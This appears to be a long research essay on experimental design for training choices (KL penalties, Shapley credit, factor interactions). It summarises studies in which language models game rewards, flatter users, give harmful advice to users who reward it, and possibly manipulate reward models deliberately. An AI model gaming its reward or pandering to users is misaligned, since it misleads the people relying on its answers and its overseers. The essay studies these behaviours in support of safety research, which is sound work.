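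The exact formula agrees with the square-root law when rewards under the reference model are normally distributed. Both then give a gain of s√(2KL), where s is the standard deviation of those rewards. They differ for a pass-or-fail check. If the reference model already passes half the time, the pass rate can rise by at most 0.5. It reaches that limit at a KL divergence of 0.69, and further divergence adds nothing. A developer using verifiable rewards therefore shouldn't assume the square-root shape.

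The dispute also doesn't affect the later fall in true quality, because the exact formula describes the reward that training optimises, not true quality. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that when the reward is imperfect, the shortfall from ideal training grows as the reward's errors increase and as the penalty weakens. In their experiments, best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit, while the common reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well below it. A curve fitted to reinforcement-learning runs therefore partly describes the algorithm, so a developer who changes the algorithm should refit the curve.

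### Eighteen runs at three penalties

Wang and colleagues held β at 0.005 in their factorial runs and varied it in a separate experiment. They continued training three language models at β = 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, for 18 runs of 400 steps each. At each setting, one run used the placebo reward model and another used a reward model that gave more reward for headers, bold text and list markers. The outcome was the number of extra formatting elements per answer, relative to the placebo.

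If training moves steadily towards the optimum of the penalised objective, the response after t steps should be

$$\Delta s(t) = A\,\big(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\big)$$

where the plateau A and the time constant τ are both proportional to 1/β. The initial slope, A/τ, should then not depend on β at all. A weaker penalty lets the model go further but doesn't make it start faster.

*Response to a higher reward for formatting, averaged over three starting models*

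| β | Plateau A (elements) | Time constant τ (steps) | Initial slope (elements per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |
| Observed power of β | −0.46 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Predicted power of β | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The initial slope behaved as predicted. The plateau varied as β^−0.46 instead of β^−1, so quadrupling the penalty lowered it by 47 per cent instead of 75. Wang and colleagues suggest that something else in the training also holds the model near its starting point, perhaps the finite step size or the clipping of large updates. A formula that adds an implicit regulariser β₀ to the penalty, so that the plateau A and the time constant τ vary as 1/(β + β₀), fits all three curves with β₀ = 0.0065. This formula has three constants. It fits almost as well as giving each curve its own A and τ, which takes six constants,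 and far better than the same formula with β₀ set to zero. The estimate of β₀ is rough, since the three starting models gave values from 0.0034 to 0.0186.

An implicit regulariser would change which levels of β are worth comparing. With β₀ at 0.0065, raising β from 0 to 0.001 strengthens the total restraint by only 15 per cent. *AGPO* swept this range and found little difference between settings, though its training set-up was different and may have had a different β₀. Doubling the restraint from its level at β = 0 would require β = 0.0065, and doubling it again would require β = 0.0195. These levels are evenly spaced in log(β + β₀), a scale that can include β = 0. A small pilot at three values of β could estimate β₀ before the main experiment.

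The time of measurement matters just as much. The fitted curves give 1.6 extra elements for the weakest penalty and 1.7 for the strongest after 10 steps, 3.8 and 3.2 after 30, and 7.3 and 3.9 after 200. A developer who measured at step 10 would conclude that the penalty has no effect. A response needs about three time constants to cover 95 per cent of the distance to its plateau, which is roughly 50 steps at β = 0.01 but 125 at 0.0025. Every run should therefore last as long as the weakest penalty needs. Measuring at several times takes little extra work, since each run passes through them anyway, and lets the developer fit the whole curve.

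These figures concern formatting. Reward gaming may take longer to settle, and honesty may not follow a curve of this shape.

### Beyond the range of the data

Fitted surfaces are least reliable outside the range of the runs. Suppose the over-optimisation law holds exactly, with the constants used above, and a developer measures the score at d = 1, 2 and 3 and fits a quadratic. The quadratic puts the peak at d = 2.67 with a score of 1.37, close to the true values of 2.72 and 1.36. But at d = 6 it predicts a score of −0.08, which would mean that the entire gain had been lost, when the true score is 0.62.

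A formula with some theory behind it can fail too, because several formulas may fit the same runs. Both β^−0.46 and 1/(β + 0.0065) describe the three plateaus that Wang and colleagues measured. At β = 0.0001, the power law predicts about 34 extra formatting elements and the implicit-regulariser formula predicts about 10. The developer would need runs at a much weaker penalty to find out which is closer.

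Wang and colleagues tested a wider range in 27 more runs, at β = 0.00125, 0.005 and 0.02. They fixed their forecasts beforehand, using β₀ = 0.0065, and compared raising the reward for formatting with lowering it. When they raised it, the response was 60, 52 and 35 per cent of the forecast, from the lowest β to the highest, and the best estimate of β₀ fell to 0.0029. When they lowered it, the response at β = 0.02 was 27 per cent larger than forecast and showed no sign of an implicit regulariser, while at β = 0.00125 answers grew until every one reached the length limit. The forecast also missed by about half at β = 0.005, which is inside the original range, so distance from the earlier data explains only part of the failure.

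Some changes are too abrupt to predict with a smooth curve. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, then improved with more data. A developer who extrapolated from the small datasets would have concluded that more data doesn't help. Gao and colleagues also caution that their law may not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, which the models they tested were not.

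In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, George Box described a game in which an opponent can always choose a surface that defeats the experimenter's design. Changing one factor at a time fails when interactions are large, a second-order fit fails on an exponential curve, and even a fine grid can miss a single spike on a flat plane. Box added that experiments have nevertheless succeeded for three hundred years, so real surfaces are evidently easier to model than the opponent's. A developer can also check the part of the surface that matters most by training at the recommended setting with several seeds before relying on the prediction. If that setting lies outside the range of the runs, it is better used as the centre of the next experiment.

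## The case for dividing the credit with Shapley values

People who ask why a model turned out well often want to divide one improvement among its causes. In the invented table, going from the all-low recipe to the all-high one cuts reward gaming by 24 points. But if we change each of the four measures alone and add up their effects, the total is 32 points or 16, depending on the starting recipe.

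Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this kind of problem in 1953, while studying cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and have to split what they earn together. For training choices, the players are the factors. A coalition is a set of factors switched to their new levels while the rest stay at their old ones, and its worth is the improvement those changes produce together. Some machine-learning researchers already report ablations this way. *SaSi* (2025), which presents a method for finding particles in electron-microscope images, uses the rule to show how much two of the method's three components add to detection accuracy.

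### Averaging over every order

As the two adaptive searches showed, the credit a factor seems to deserve depends on when the developer switches it. The Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[w(T\cup\{i\})-w(T)\big]$$

Here N is the set of all n factors, T is a coalition that leaves out factor i, and w(T) is its worth. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in T come before i.

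To apply this to the invented table, let k, l, v and s equal 1 when the developer has switched to a strong penalty, short episodes, a verifiable reward and a large model, and 0 otherwise. The reduction in gaming, in percentage points, is then

$$w = 14k + 4l + 20v - 6s - 16kv + 8ks$$

The first four terms are the effects of each change made alone. The −16 is the overlap between the penalty and the verifiable reward, and the +8 is the extra benefit of the penalty in a large model. The penalty's contribution depends on which of those two changes the developer has already made.

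*The penalty's contribution in the 24 possible orders*

| Already switched | Reduction from adding the penalty (points) | Proportion of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 1/3 |
| Verifiable reward only | −2 | 1/6 |
| Large model only | 22 | 1/6 |
| Both | 6 | 1/3 |

The weighted average is 10 points. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) describes a quicker method, which splits each term of the formula equally among its factors. The penalty gets 14 − 8 + 4 = 10, short episodes 4, the verifiable reward 20 − 8 = 12, and the large model −6 + 4 = −2. These shares add up to 24.

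The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the total change. Symmetry requires equal shares for two factors that make the same difference to every coalition. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a factor that never changes the outcome. Linearity requires the shares of a sum of outcomes to equal the sums of the separate shares, so a developer who averages gaming over two sets of tasks can average the shares too.

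### Why the shares match the main effects

The four shares are the main effects from the factorial analysis with their signs reversed, because a reduction is positive in a share. A main effect averages the same contributions with equal weights. For the penalty, the average is (14 − 2 + 22 + 6)/4, which is also 10.

The two averages agree because the verifiable reward is already in place half the time under either set of weights, and so is the large model. The penalty therefore gets half of each of its two-factor terms in both averages. A three-factor term counts towards the penalty only when both other factors are already in place, which happens in a third of the orders but only a quarter of the combinations. So each factor gets a third of a three-factor term under the Shapley value and a quarter under the main effect.

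Game theorists call the equally weighted average the Banzhaf value. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, derive a formula for it that matches the signed sum statisticians use for a main effect. The Banzhaf value satisfies every axiom except efficiency, which matters when safeguards are redundant. In the earlier example of four redundant safeguards, the main effects are 3.75 points each, so they add up to only 15 of the 30 points by which the safeguards together cut gaming. The Shapley value gives each safeguard 7.5 points, which add up to the full 30.

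Both measures can also be found by fitting a formula without interactions. Ordinary least squares over all the combinations gives the Banzhaf values, and a weighted fit that must match the first and last recipes exactly gives the Shapley values. In the invented table, both fits give the same slopes, but the ordinary fit predicts gaming rates of 32 and 8 per cent for the first and last recipes, when the actual rates are 34 and 10 per cent.

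Marichal and Mathonet also generalise the Banzhaf value to cases where some combinations are more likely than others. Suppose a developer expects to use verifiable rewards in 90 per cent of future recipes and a large model in half, choosing each independently. The penalty's value is then 14 − 16 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.5 = 3.6 points. This is a good answer to the complaint that factorial averages give too much weight to recipes nobody would use, but the shares again need not add up to any particular total.

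### The choice of comparison

A factor's Shapley value depends on which two recipes the developer compares. If they keep the model size fixed and switch only the other three factors, the shares of credit change.

*Shares of the reduction in gaming (percentage points)*

| Comparison | Penalty | Short episodes | Verifiable reward | Large model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four factors switched | 10 | 4 | 12 | −2 | 24 |
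| Small model throughout | 6 | 4 | 12 | – | 22 |
| Large model throughout | 14 | 4 | 12 | – | 30 |

The verifiable reward gets twice as much credit as the penalty with a small model, but less credit than the penalty with a large one. Saying that one of them "did more" makes sense only if we name the two recipes being compared.

The direction of the comparison doesn't matter. Switching the measures off one by one, starting from the all-high recipe, gives the same shares.

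If the only candidate causes of the difference between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were richer pretraining, better data and better interventions after pretraining, the two released models would be two of the eight possible combinations. Anthropic would have to train the other six to settle the question.

### Interactions and shares of variance

Researchers can report how factors interact alongside the shares. The game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed measuring the interaction between players i and j by averaging

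$$w(T\cup\{i,j\})-w(T\cup\{i\})-w(T\cup\{j\})+w(T)$$

over all coalitions T that contain neither. A Shapley interaction index weights the coalitions by orders, and a Banzhaf index weights them equally. In the invented table, both give −16 for the penalty and the verifiable reward, and +8 for the penalty and scale. These are twice the size of the factorial contrasts. A negative index for two helpful measures means that they partly duplicate each other.

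An analyst who reports interactions separately has to adjust the individual terms to avoid counting anything twice. For the invented table, this gives the formula for w again, with 14, 4, 20 and −6 for the four factors and −16 and +8 for the two pairs. These six numbers reproduce all sixteen outcomes.

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) divides up the variance of the outcome, instead of its change, when the levels of all the factors are drawn at random. Each factor and each interaction gets a part. A factor's first-order Sobol index is its own part as a fraction of the total variance. Its total Sobol index also includes the parts for every interaction that involves it. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen showed how to apply Shapley values to this variance, splitting each interaction's part equally among its factors.

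*Percentage of the variance among the sixteen invented outcomes*

| Factor | First-order Sobol index | Total Sobol index | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 29 | 52 | 41 |
| Short episodes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable reward | 42 | 60 | 51 |
| Large model | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum | 77 | 123 | 100 |

The first-order indices leave out interactions, and the total indices count each one twice. All three columns lose the sign of the effect, so the table can't show that the large model makes gaming slightly worse on average. *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis* (Garouani and Barhrhouj, 2025) makes the same criticism of functional ANOVA, which identifies the settings that matter but not which way to change them. Shares of variance also depend on the range of levels tested. If the developer had tested a wider range of β, the penalty would probably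 have accounted for a larger share.

### Three games for hyperparameters

The most developed use of Shapley values on training choices is for hyperparameters, which are the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its learning rate. Wever and colleagues define several games with the same players but different measures of a coalition's worth.

The ablation game compares a default configuration with a tuned one. A coalition's worth is the model's performance when the hyperparameters in it take their tuned values and the rest keep their defaults. The example with the invented table uses this game. In the sensitivity game, the worth is how much performance varies when the coalition's hyperparameters vary at random and the others stay at their defaults, which is closely related to functional ANOVA. In the tunability game, the worth is the best performance achievable by tuning only the coalition's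 hyperparameters.

The tunability and sensitivity games can score the same hyperparameters differently. Suppose two hyperparameters each add one point to performance when set to their best value, and one has two possible values while the other has ten. Each scores 1 in the tunability game. In the sensitivity game, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, because a random draw seldom hits the best of ten values. If the default is already the best configuration, both tunability scores fall to zero, as they should if the question is whether to tune, but the sensitivity scores stay the same.

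The choice of game also matters on real data. In a transformer-training task from the PD1 benchmark, the ablation game attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. The tunability game gave the learning rate and the optimiser's momentum equal importance, with a negative interaction between them. Tuning the momentum would have worked about as well, but the configuration analysed in the ablation game happened to rely on the learning rate. An analyst who saw only the ablation result would have concluded that momentum hardly matters.

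Wever and colleagues then asked how many interactions they needed to describe the tunability games. They used four benchmarks:

- lcbench, with seven hyperparameters of neural networks on 34 datasets
- rbv2_ranger, with eight hyperparameters of random forests on 119 datasets
- PD1, with four hyperparameters on four deep-learning tasks
- JAHS-Bench-201, with ten hyperparameters and architecture choices on three image datasets.

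They found many interactions among four or more hyperparameters, but these were small. A description that included interactions among at most three hyperparameters explained almost all the variation in the coalitions' worth (R² close to 1).

The result is much more informative for some benchmarks than for others. PD1 has four hyperparameters, so stopping at three-way interactions leaves out only one term. JAHS-Bench-201 has ten, and the description uses 175 of 1,023 possible terms. The R² also gives extra weight to very small and very large coalitions. For at least three of the benchmarks, the outcomes came from models fitted to earlier training runs, and those models may have smoothed away some complicated interactions. The finding gives some support to designs that neglect high-order interactions, but the outcome was always predictive performance, and redundant safeguards could behave quite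 differently.

The scores were useful for tuning. On several lcbench datasets, Wever and colleagues used the tunability game and functional ANOVA to each select the two most important hyperparameters, then tuned only the selected pair. Tuning the tunability game's pair usually led to high accuracy sooner.

### Training in stages

Plain Shapley values treat every order as possible, but developers train a model in a fixed order, and each stage starts from the model the last one produced. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two identical sets of data. The first adds 5 points of performance at stage one. The second adds 1 point at stage two, because the model has already learned most of what the set contains. If the second set would also have added 5 points to the untrained model, the Shapley value gives 3 points to each.

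An alternative, Asymmetric Data Shapley, sorts the contributions into ordered groups. It keeps everything from earlier groups in place and averages only over the orderings within each group, so each group gets credit for exactly what it added to the earlier ones. In the example, the two sets get 5 and 1.

Some coalitions may not make sense. Zheng and colleagues describe a service that corrects the labels in a dataset. Computing the plain Shapley value requires a value for the service without a dataset, which the analyst has to make up. The strength of a KL penalty raises the same problem in a recipe with no reinforcement learning.

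Pretraining comes before the other three choices in the invented experiment, so model size can be treated as an earlier group. Its share is then −6, which is its effect in the all-low recipe. The penalty gets 14, short episodes 4 and the verifiable reward 12, and the total is still 24. The penalty's share rises from 10 to 14 because it now receives the whole benefit of its interaction with size. Every combination in the table is possible, so the plain version is well defined too. The fixed order suits a developer who takes the pretrained model as given, and the plain version suits one who is also choosing that model.

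Zheng and colleagues tested their method on language models that learned to predict consumers' ratings of products. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer chose one of three small datasets, in which 30, 60 or 90 per cent of the ratings came from the wrong preferences, and fine-tuned the model on it. Across four models and 15 repetitions, buying the dataset with the highest Asymmetric Data Shapley value led to lower final error than choosing at random or by leave-one-out ablation. Leave-one-out did worse because the datasets partly duplicated each other, so removing any one of them seemed to make little difference.

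This is good evidence that averaging over coalitions can improve decisions when options are redundant. But the three datasets in a round formed a single group, so within each round the method was the ordinary Shapley value. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary Shapley values across all 30 rounds, which would have required an enormous number of training runs.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026) addresses a simpler question: how would the final model have behaved without one stage's updates? Its method estimates the answer without retraining. It records each update during training, then uses a linear approximation to calculate how that update's effect carries through all the later ones.

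To check the estimates, they retrained models with one of three stages skipped and correlated the estimated effects with the actual ones over many test examples. For a Gemma language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97 for the three stages. For a network that classified photographs of faces, they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. The theoretical limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of updates after the stage, so early stages are the hardest to assess. This seriously limits the method's use for measuring how much pretraining contributed.

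In another test, they divided the toxicity training into ten stages and estimated which stages had taught the model to associate toxicity with mentions of race, gender or religion. Retraining without the top three stages weakened the association, as the estimates predicted. This test is closer to measuring an alignment outcome than most of the evidence on Shapley values, although it concerns one bias in a classifier.

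Skipping one stage is a form of leave-one-out ablation, so the stages' separate effects may not sum to their combined effect. In the example with the two identical datasets, skipping either stage removes only 1 point, although together they add 6. The linear approximation also estimates the effect of skipping several updates by summing their separate effects, so it would miss any interaction between stages.

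### The number of runs

An exact Shapley value needs the full factorial, and it is less precise than a main effect. With one run of each of the 16 combinations, the variance of a share is 0.33σ², compared with 0.25σ² for a main effect, because half the weight falls on adding the factor first or last. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, each share has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The shares must add up to the measured difference between two single runs, which has a standard error of 11.3 points.

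Sampling some of the orders at random reduces the number of combinations to run. With ten factors, twenty random orders need at most 182 of the 1,024 combinations, since every order starts and ends with the same two. Another approach is to run a fraction of the combinations and fit a model to predict the rest. The shares then depend on the model, which inherits any aliasing in the fraction.

The half fraction of the invented experiment recovers all four shares exactly, because the shares equal the main effects when there are no interactions among three or more factors. But it can't recover the shares for each model size, which depend on the interaction between the penalty and scale. That interaction is aliased with the one between episode length and the reward. If the interaction between episode length and the reward were the real one, the penalty's share would be 10 points for both model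 sizes, instead of 6 and 14.

*ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) selects the combinations to test one at a time. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, then selects the combination expected to reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values most. On 15 test problems with 8 to 101 players, it was at least as accurate as established methods for almost every number of combinations tested. One problem had 16 hyperparameters, which gave 65,536 combinations, and the method could test at most 512 of them. Most developers could not afford 512 reinforcement-learning runs on a large model. The method also treats each result as almost exact, so it would need changes to handle training runs whose results vary with the seed.

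Some kinds of training have a mathematical structure that makes most of the runs unnecessary. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, wanted to divide credit among nine sources of preference data. They used methods that train directly on preference pairs. If each stage of training reaches its ideal solution, a source changes the relative log-probability of any two answers by the same amount, whichever sources came before it. The log-probabilities under any coalition are then

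$$\log \pi_T(y\mid x) = \log \pi_0(y\mid x) + \sum_{i\in T}\big[\log \pi_i(y\mid x)-\log \pi_0(y\mid x)\big] + c_T(x)$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π_i is the model trained on source i alone, and c_T(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. Nine training runs can therefore replace 511.

Real training stops short of the ideal solution, so Tamine and colleagues checked the formula against models trained on some coalitions of three, six and nine sources. Across four small language models, the gap between the reconstructed and trained preferences was at most twice the gap between two runs that differed only in their seed. They then used the formula to pick answers from a fixed list for every coalition, and scored the answers with three reward models. The shares were broadly similar across the reward models, but two sources, ShareGPT and UltraChat, stood out under only one of them, so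 the credit depends partly on how the developer measures alignment.

This saving works because the theory rules out interactions between sources in log-probability. It would not apply to the four factors in the invented experiment, where the main aim is to find out how the factors interact. A KL penalty, for instance, changes how far the model moves in response to everything else.

### What one share leaves out

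A single number per factor can mislead a developer deciding what to keep. The penalty's share of 10 points is an average of 14, −2, 22 and 6. The −2 applies to a developer with a verifiable reward and a small model, who would be better off without the penalty. Similarly, the large model's share is −2, even though it helps under a strong penalty. With four redundant safeguards, each gets 7.5 points, yet removing any one changes nothing and removing all four loses 30 points.

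Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the share measures credit, and that other questions can be answered with other numbers from the same calculation. The interaction index shows that the penalty and the verifiable reward overlap. The tunability game showed that momentum could have replaced the learning rate. Fixing the reward and the model size gives the effect for the recipe in use.

I don't think this makes the share a good guide to decisions, because each of these additions comes from the table of outcomes and doesn't depend on the share.

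## How much training choices interact, and whether small models show it

If training choices did not interact, an ablation, a small fractional factorial and a set of Shapley values would give the same estimates apart from random error, and a developer could use whichever took the fewest runs. The evidence so far suggests that interactions have small effects on how well a model predicts text but often large effects on how it behaves.

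### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, crossed five published improvements to language models, each either on or off:

- E replaces most feed-forward layers with sets of small "expert" networks, a few of which process each token.
- M replaces the usual optimiser, the rule for updating the model's weights, with a newer one called Muon.
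- H replaces six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory of the text.
- S adds normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers.
- G adds a gate to the output of each attention layer and narrows other layers to make room for it.

The design was a resolution V half fraction, consisting of the 16 combinations with an odd number of switches on. Sengupta trained each combination with two seeds, on about 300 million tokens. The models used about 51 million parameters per token. The outcome was prediction loss on held-out text, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, measured in nats. Prediction loss is not an alignment outcome, and lowering it doesn't make a model more honest or less likely to game its reward.

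*Effects on prediction loss, in thousandths of a nat (main effects in bold, interactions elsewhere)*

| | E | M | H | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (experts) | **−98.3** | −9.2 | +0.3 | −11.1 | −6.8 |
| M (Muon) | | **−50.6** | +12.2 | −0.4 | +11.6 |
| H (hybrid attention) | | | **−36.5** | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| S (normalisation) | | | | **−19.4** | −5.2 |
| G (gate) | | | | | **+1.8** |

The gains from individual training choices mostly add together. Interactions account for about 4 per cent of the variation among the sixteen combinations, compared with 23 per cent in the invented table. A typical interaction is about a seventh the size of a typical main effect, below the quarter that Frey considers normal. But the interactions are not just noise, since six of the ten exceed Sengupta's allowance for chance and the largest three had the same sign with both seeds.

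Even interactions this small can change a close decision. The hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 nats with the usual optimiser but only about half as much, 0.024, with Muon. Among the runs with a single change, the hybrid did better than the extra normalisation by 0.047 nats. In the recipe with all five changes, the fitted effects imply that removing the normalisation would raise the loss by 0.013 nats more than removing the hybrid would. A developer would therefore rank these two changes differently depending on whether they added changes one at a time or removed them one at a time.

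Adding the gate to the plain baseline lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in the one seed tested, but its main effect, averaged over the other training choices, was close to zero. The gate's interaction with Muon may be part of the reason. On average, the gate lowered the loss by 0.010 nats with the usual optimiser and raised it by 0.013 nats with Muon.

Pairwise interactions can't explain the whole difference, because they predict that the gate would slightly raise the loss of the plain baseline. The half fraction leaves out that baseline, and the baseline's actual loss was about 0.02 nats higher than the fitted effects predict. Any of the five changes would therefore look about 0.02 nats better when added alone. Interactions among three or more changes probably account for the gap, and each could be tiny, since sixteen of them contribute.

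Those higher-order interactions also make the table less certain, because each entry includes one of them. The figure for the gate and Muon, for example, includes the three-way interaction of the other changes. The main effect of the experts is also hard to interpret. Models with experts had about three times as many parameters in total, so some of the gain may come from size.

### Two kinds of supervision that work only together

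Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) found a much larger interaction in an experiment on agents. *Learning What vs. Learning How* separates knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to operate the interface through which the model acts. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on successful solutions recorded through other interfaces, on practice with the target interface, or on both. The interface practice gave the model the steps to carry out, so it taught very little about solving the tasks.

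*Tasks solved through the target interface (%)*

| Benchmark | Neither | Task solutions only | Interface practice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (function calling) | 44.6 | 8.5 | 32.5 | 58.8 |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 3.7 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 34.4 |
| Reasoning Gym (puzzles) | 18.0 | 19.8 | 20.0 | 37.0 |

On BFCL, training on task solutions and training through practice each lowered the success rate when used alone, but together they raised it by 14 points. The interaction is +31 points, larger than either main effect (−5 for the task solutions and +19 for the practice). If the two separate losses simply added up, the predicted success rate would be below zero. An adaptive one-factor-at-a-time search would reject both changes and stop at the starting rate of 44.6 per cent.

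The pattern held when Lee and colleagues repeated the training four times. More data alone doesn't explain it, because on MedAgentBench training on the combination also did better than training on an equally large set of ordinary solutions that included the target interface. The experiment measured task success, not alignment, but it shows that a training choice can help or harm depending on one other choice.

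### Consistency training in different models

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides more direct evidence about alignment outcomes. Consistency training teaches a model to give consistent answers. One method samples several answers to a question, keeps the one the model assigns the highest probability, and fine-tunes the model on it. Developers like such methods because they need few or no human labels, but a model that consistently misbehaves may learn to do so more reliably.

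The team tested seven methods on seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to misbehave in one of four ways: gaming its reward, agreeing with users' wrong answers (sycophancy), giving harmful advice that spread to other topics (emergent misalignment), or relying on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews. They then applied consistency training and measured the change in misbehaviour. The table covers one family of models and the five methods that generate new training answers.

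*Average change in misbehaviour after consistency training (percentage points)*

| Misbehaviour | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | Llama 70B, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | −16.0 | −14.9 | +23.0 |
| Sycophancy | +19.8 | −0.2 | +8.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −2.6 | −0.3 | −22.2 |
| Misleading cue | −0.3 | +1.8 | −25.5 |

Sycophancy rose by an average of 9.8 points across the two 8-billion-parameter models, but that average doesn't represent either model. Someone who tested only the instruction-tuned model would conclude that consistency training is harmless, which would be wrong for a recipe that applies it before instruction tuning. Differences in initial sycophancy might explain part of the gap between the models. Sycophancy averaged 78 per cent across all the models before consistency training, so some had little room to get worse.

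Scale seems to matter even more for reward gaming. Consistency training reduced it in 58 per cent of runs on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of the ten runs at 70 billion. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models game their reward more coherently, which makes the behaviour stable enough for consistency training to reinforce. In a separate test on the 8-billion-parameter model, replacing half of its training answers with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model removed nearly all of the benefit, so the larger model's answers may contribute to the reversal.

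However, the evidence for the reversal is weak, because the ten runs at 70 billion parameters may not be independent. They are five methods applied to each of two misbehaving models, with a single seed. If the result depends mainly on the starting model, there are effectively only two observations. If each had a 58 per cent chance of reducing reward gaming, both would fail to do so about 18 per cent of the time. Ten independent runs with the same chance would all fail only about once in 6,000 tries.

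The larger models were also trained with half the learning rate of the smaller ones and made 20 passes over the data, compared with 3 for reward gaming in the smaller models. Twenty passes over a model's own answers could entrench a behaviour at any size. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model took about 20 minutes, so it would take little compute to train it with the larger models' settings and see whether the reversal appears there too.

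### The same models under different scaffolds

Interactions also occur when developers test a finished model. A scaffold is a program that wraps a model and organises its work, for example by splitting a question into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a full factorial experiment with six models, four configurations (direct questions and three scaffolds) and four safety benchmarks, totalling 60,112 scored answers. The experiment involved no training, so it isolates the effect of the test conditions.

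One of the scaffolds, map-reduce, has the model break a question into sub-questions, answer them separately and combine the answers. On a sycophancy benchmark, it raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by 0.4 points, but that average combines large effects in opposite directions.

*Answers that resist the user's opinion (%)*

| Model | Direct question | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
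| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

The scaffold also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 38 points to 16. A developer comparing two training recipes through this scaffold might therefore find a smaller difference than one who asked the questions directly.

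The effect of map-reduce also depended on the benchmark. It lowered scores on a test of common misconceptions by 19.3 points and raised scores on a test of when to refuse by 8.4. Some of this comes from the question format, because the sub-questions usually left out the multiple-choice options. Restoring the options on two benchmarks recovered 40 to 91 per cent of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4. Gringras therefore warns against reading the lower scores as a decline in the models' underlying safety.

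The scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variance across the whole experiment, even though map-reduce, one of the four configurations, lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 points. A drop of that size in one of four configurations accounts for only about half a per cent of the variance because each outcome is a single safe or unsafe answer, and answers vary mostly for other reasons. A small share of variance is therefore a poor reason to leave a factor out.

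An experiment on training should either keep the test conditions the same for every run or cross them with the training choices. Crossing them adds relatively little compute, because the developer can test each trained model in several ways without retraining it.

### Why loss may be more additive than behaviour

Two training changes can have exactly additive effects on loss and still interact strongly in their effects on behaviour. Loss is an average of logarithms over millions of tokens, so improvements that multiply the probability of the right token add up. Behaviour, however, often depends on getting many things right at once. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model's loss on the correct action is 0.10 nats per step. The model completes the task with probability e⁻², or 14 per cent. If two changes each lower the loss by 0.04 nats per step, either one alone raises the success rate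 to 30 per cent, a gain of 17 points. Together they raise it to 67 per cent, a gain of 53 points, which is more than the sum of their separate gains.

An interaction can depend on whether we measure outcomes in percentages or log-odds, since a rise from 50 to 60 per cent is about the same in log-odds as a rise from 90 to 93 per cent. Changing units can't turn an improvement into a deterioration, though, so when a training choice helps one model and harms another, there must be at least two mechanisms with opposite effects. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, solutions recorded through other interfaces seem to have taught the model how to solve the tasks while damaging its ability to use the target interface. Practice with the target interface repaired the damage.

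The choice of factors probably also matters. Researchers developed Sengupta's five changes to improve text prediction, and most changed a loss of about 3.7 nats by a few hundredths of a nat. Small changes to a smooth outcome tend to be nearly additive. Wever and colleagues found that high-order interactions between hyperparameters had little effect on predictive performance. By contrast, alignment outcomes are often side effects of training for something else, and choices such as replacing a reward model with a test suite are much larger changes.

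These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by measuring loss and honesty in the same factorial experiment. Until someone does, the near-additivity of loss doesn't justify using a small fractional design to study reward gaming.

### Why the effect of scale can change direction

Scale is one of the four factors in the invented experiment, and its interactions determine whether results from small models apply to large ones. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied these interactions in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used reinforcement learning to train eleven chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments with three seeds each. In every environment, half of the users rewarded bad answers, such as encouragement to start smoking or agreement with their politics. The researchers measured how much more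 harmfully the model treated those users than the others.

Larger models did less harm in an environment where the model acted as a therapist, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They did more harm in environments where the model gave general advice (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72). Averaging the three results would wrongly suggest that size has a weak effect in each environment.

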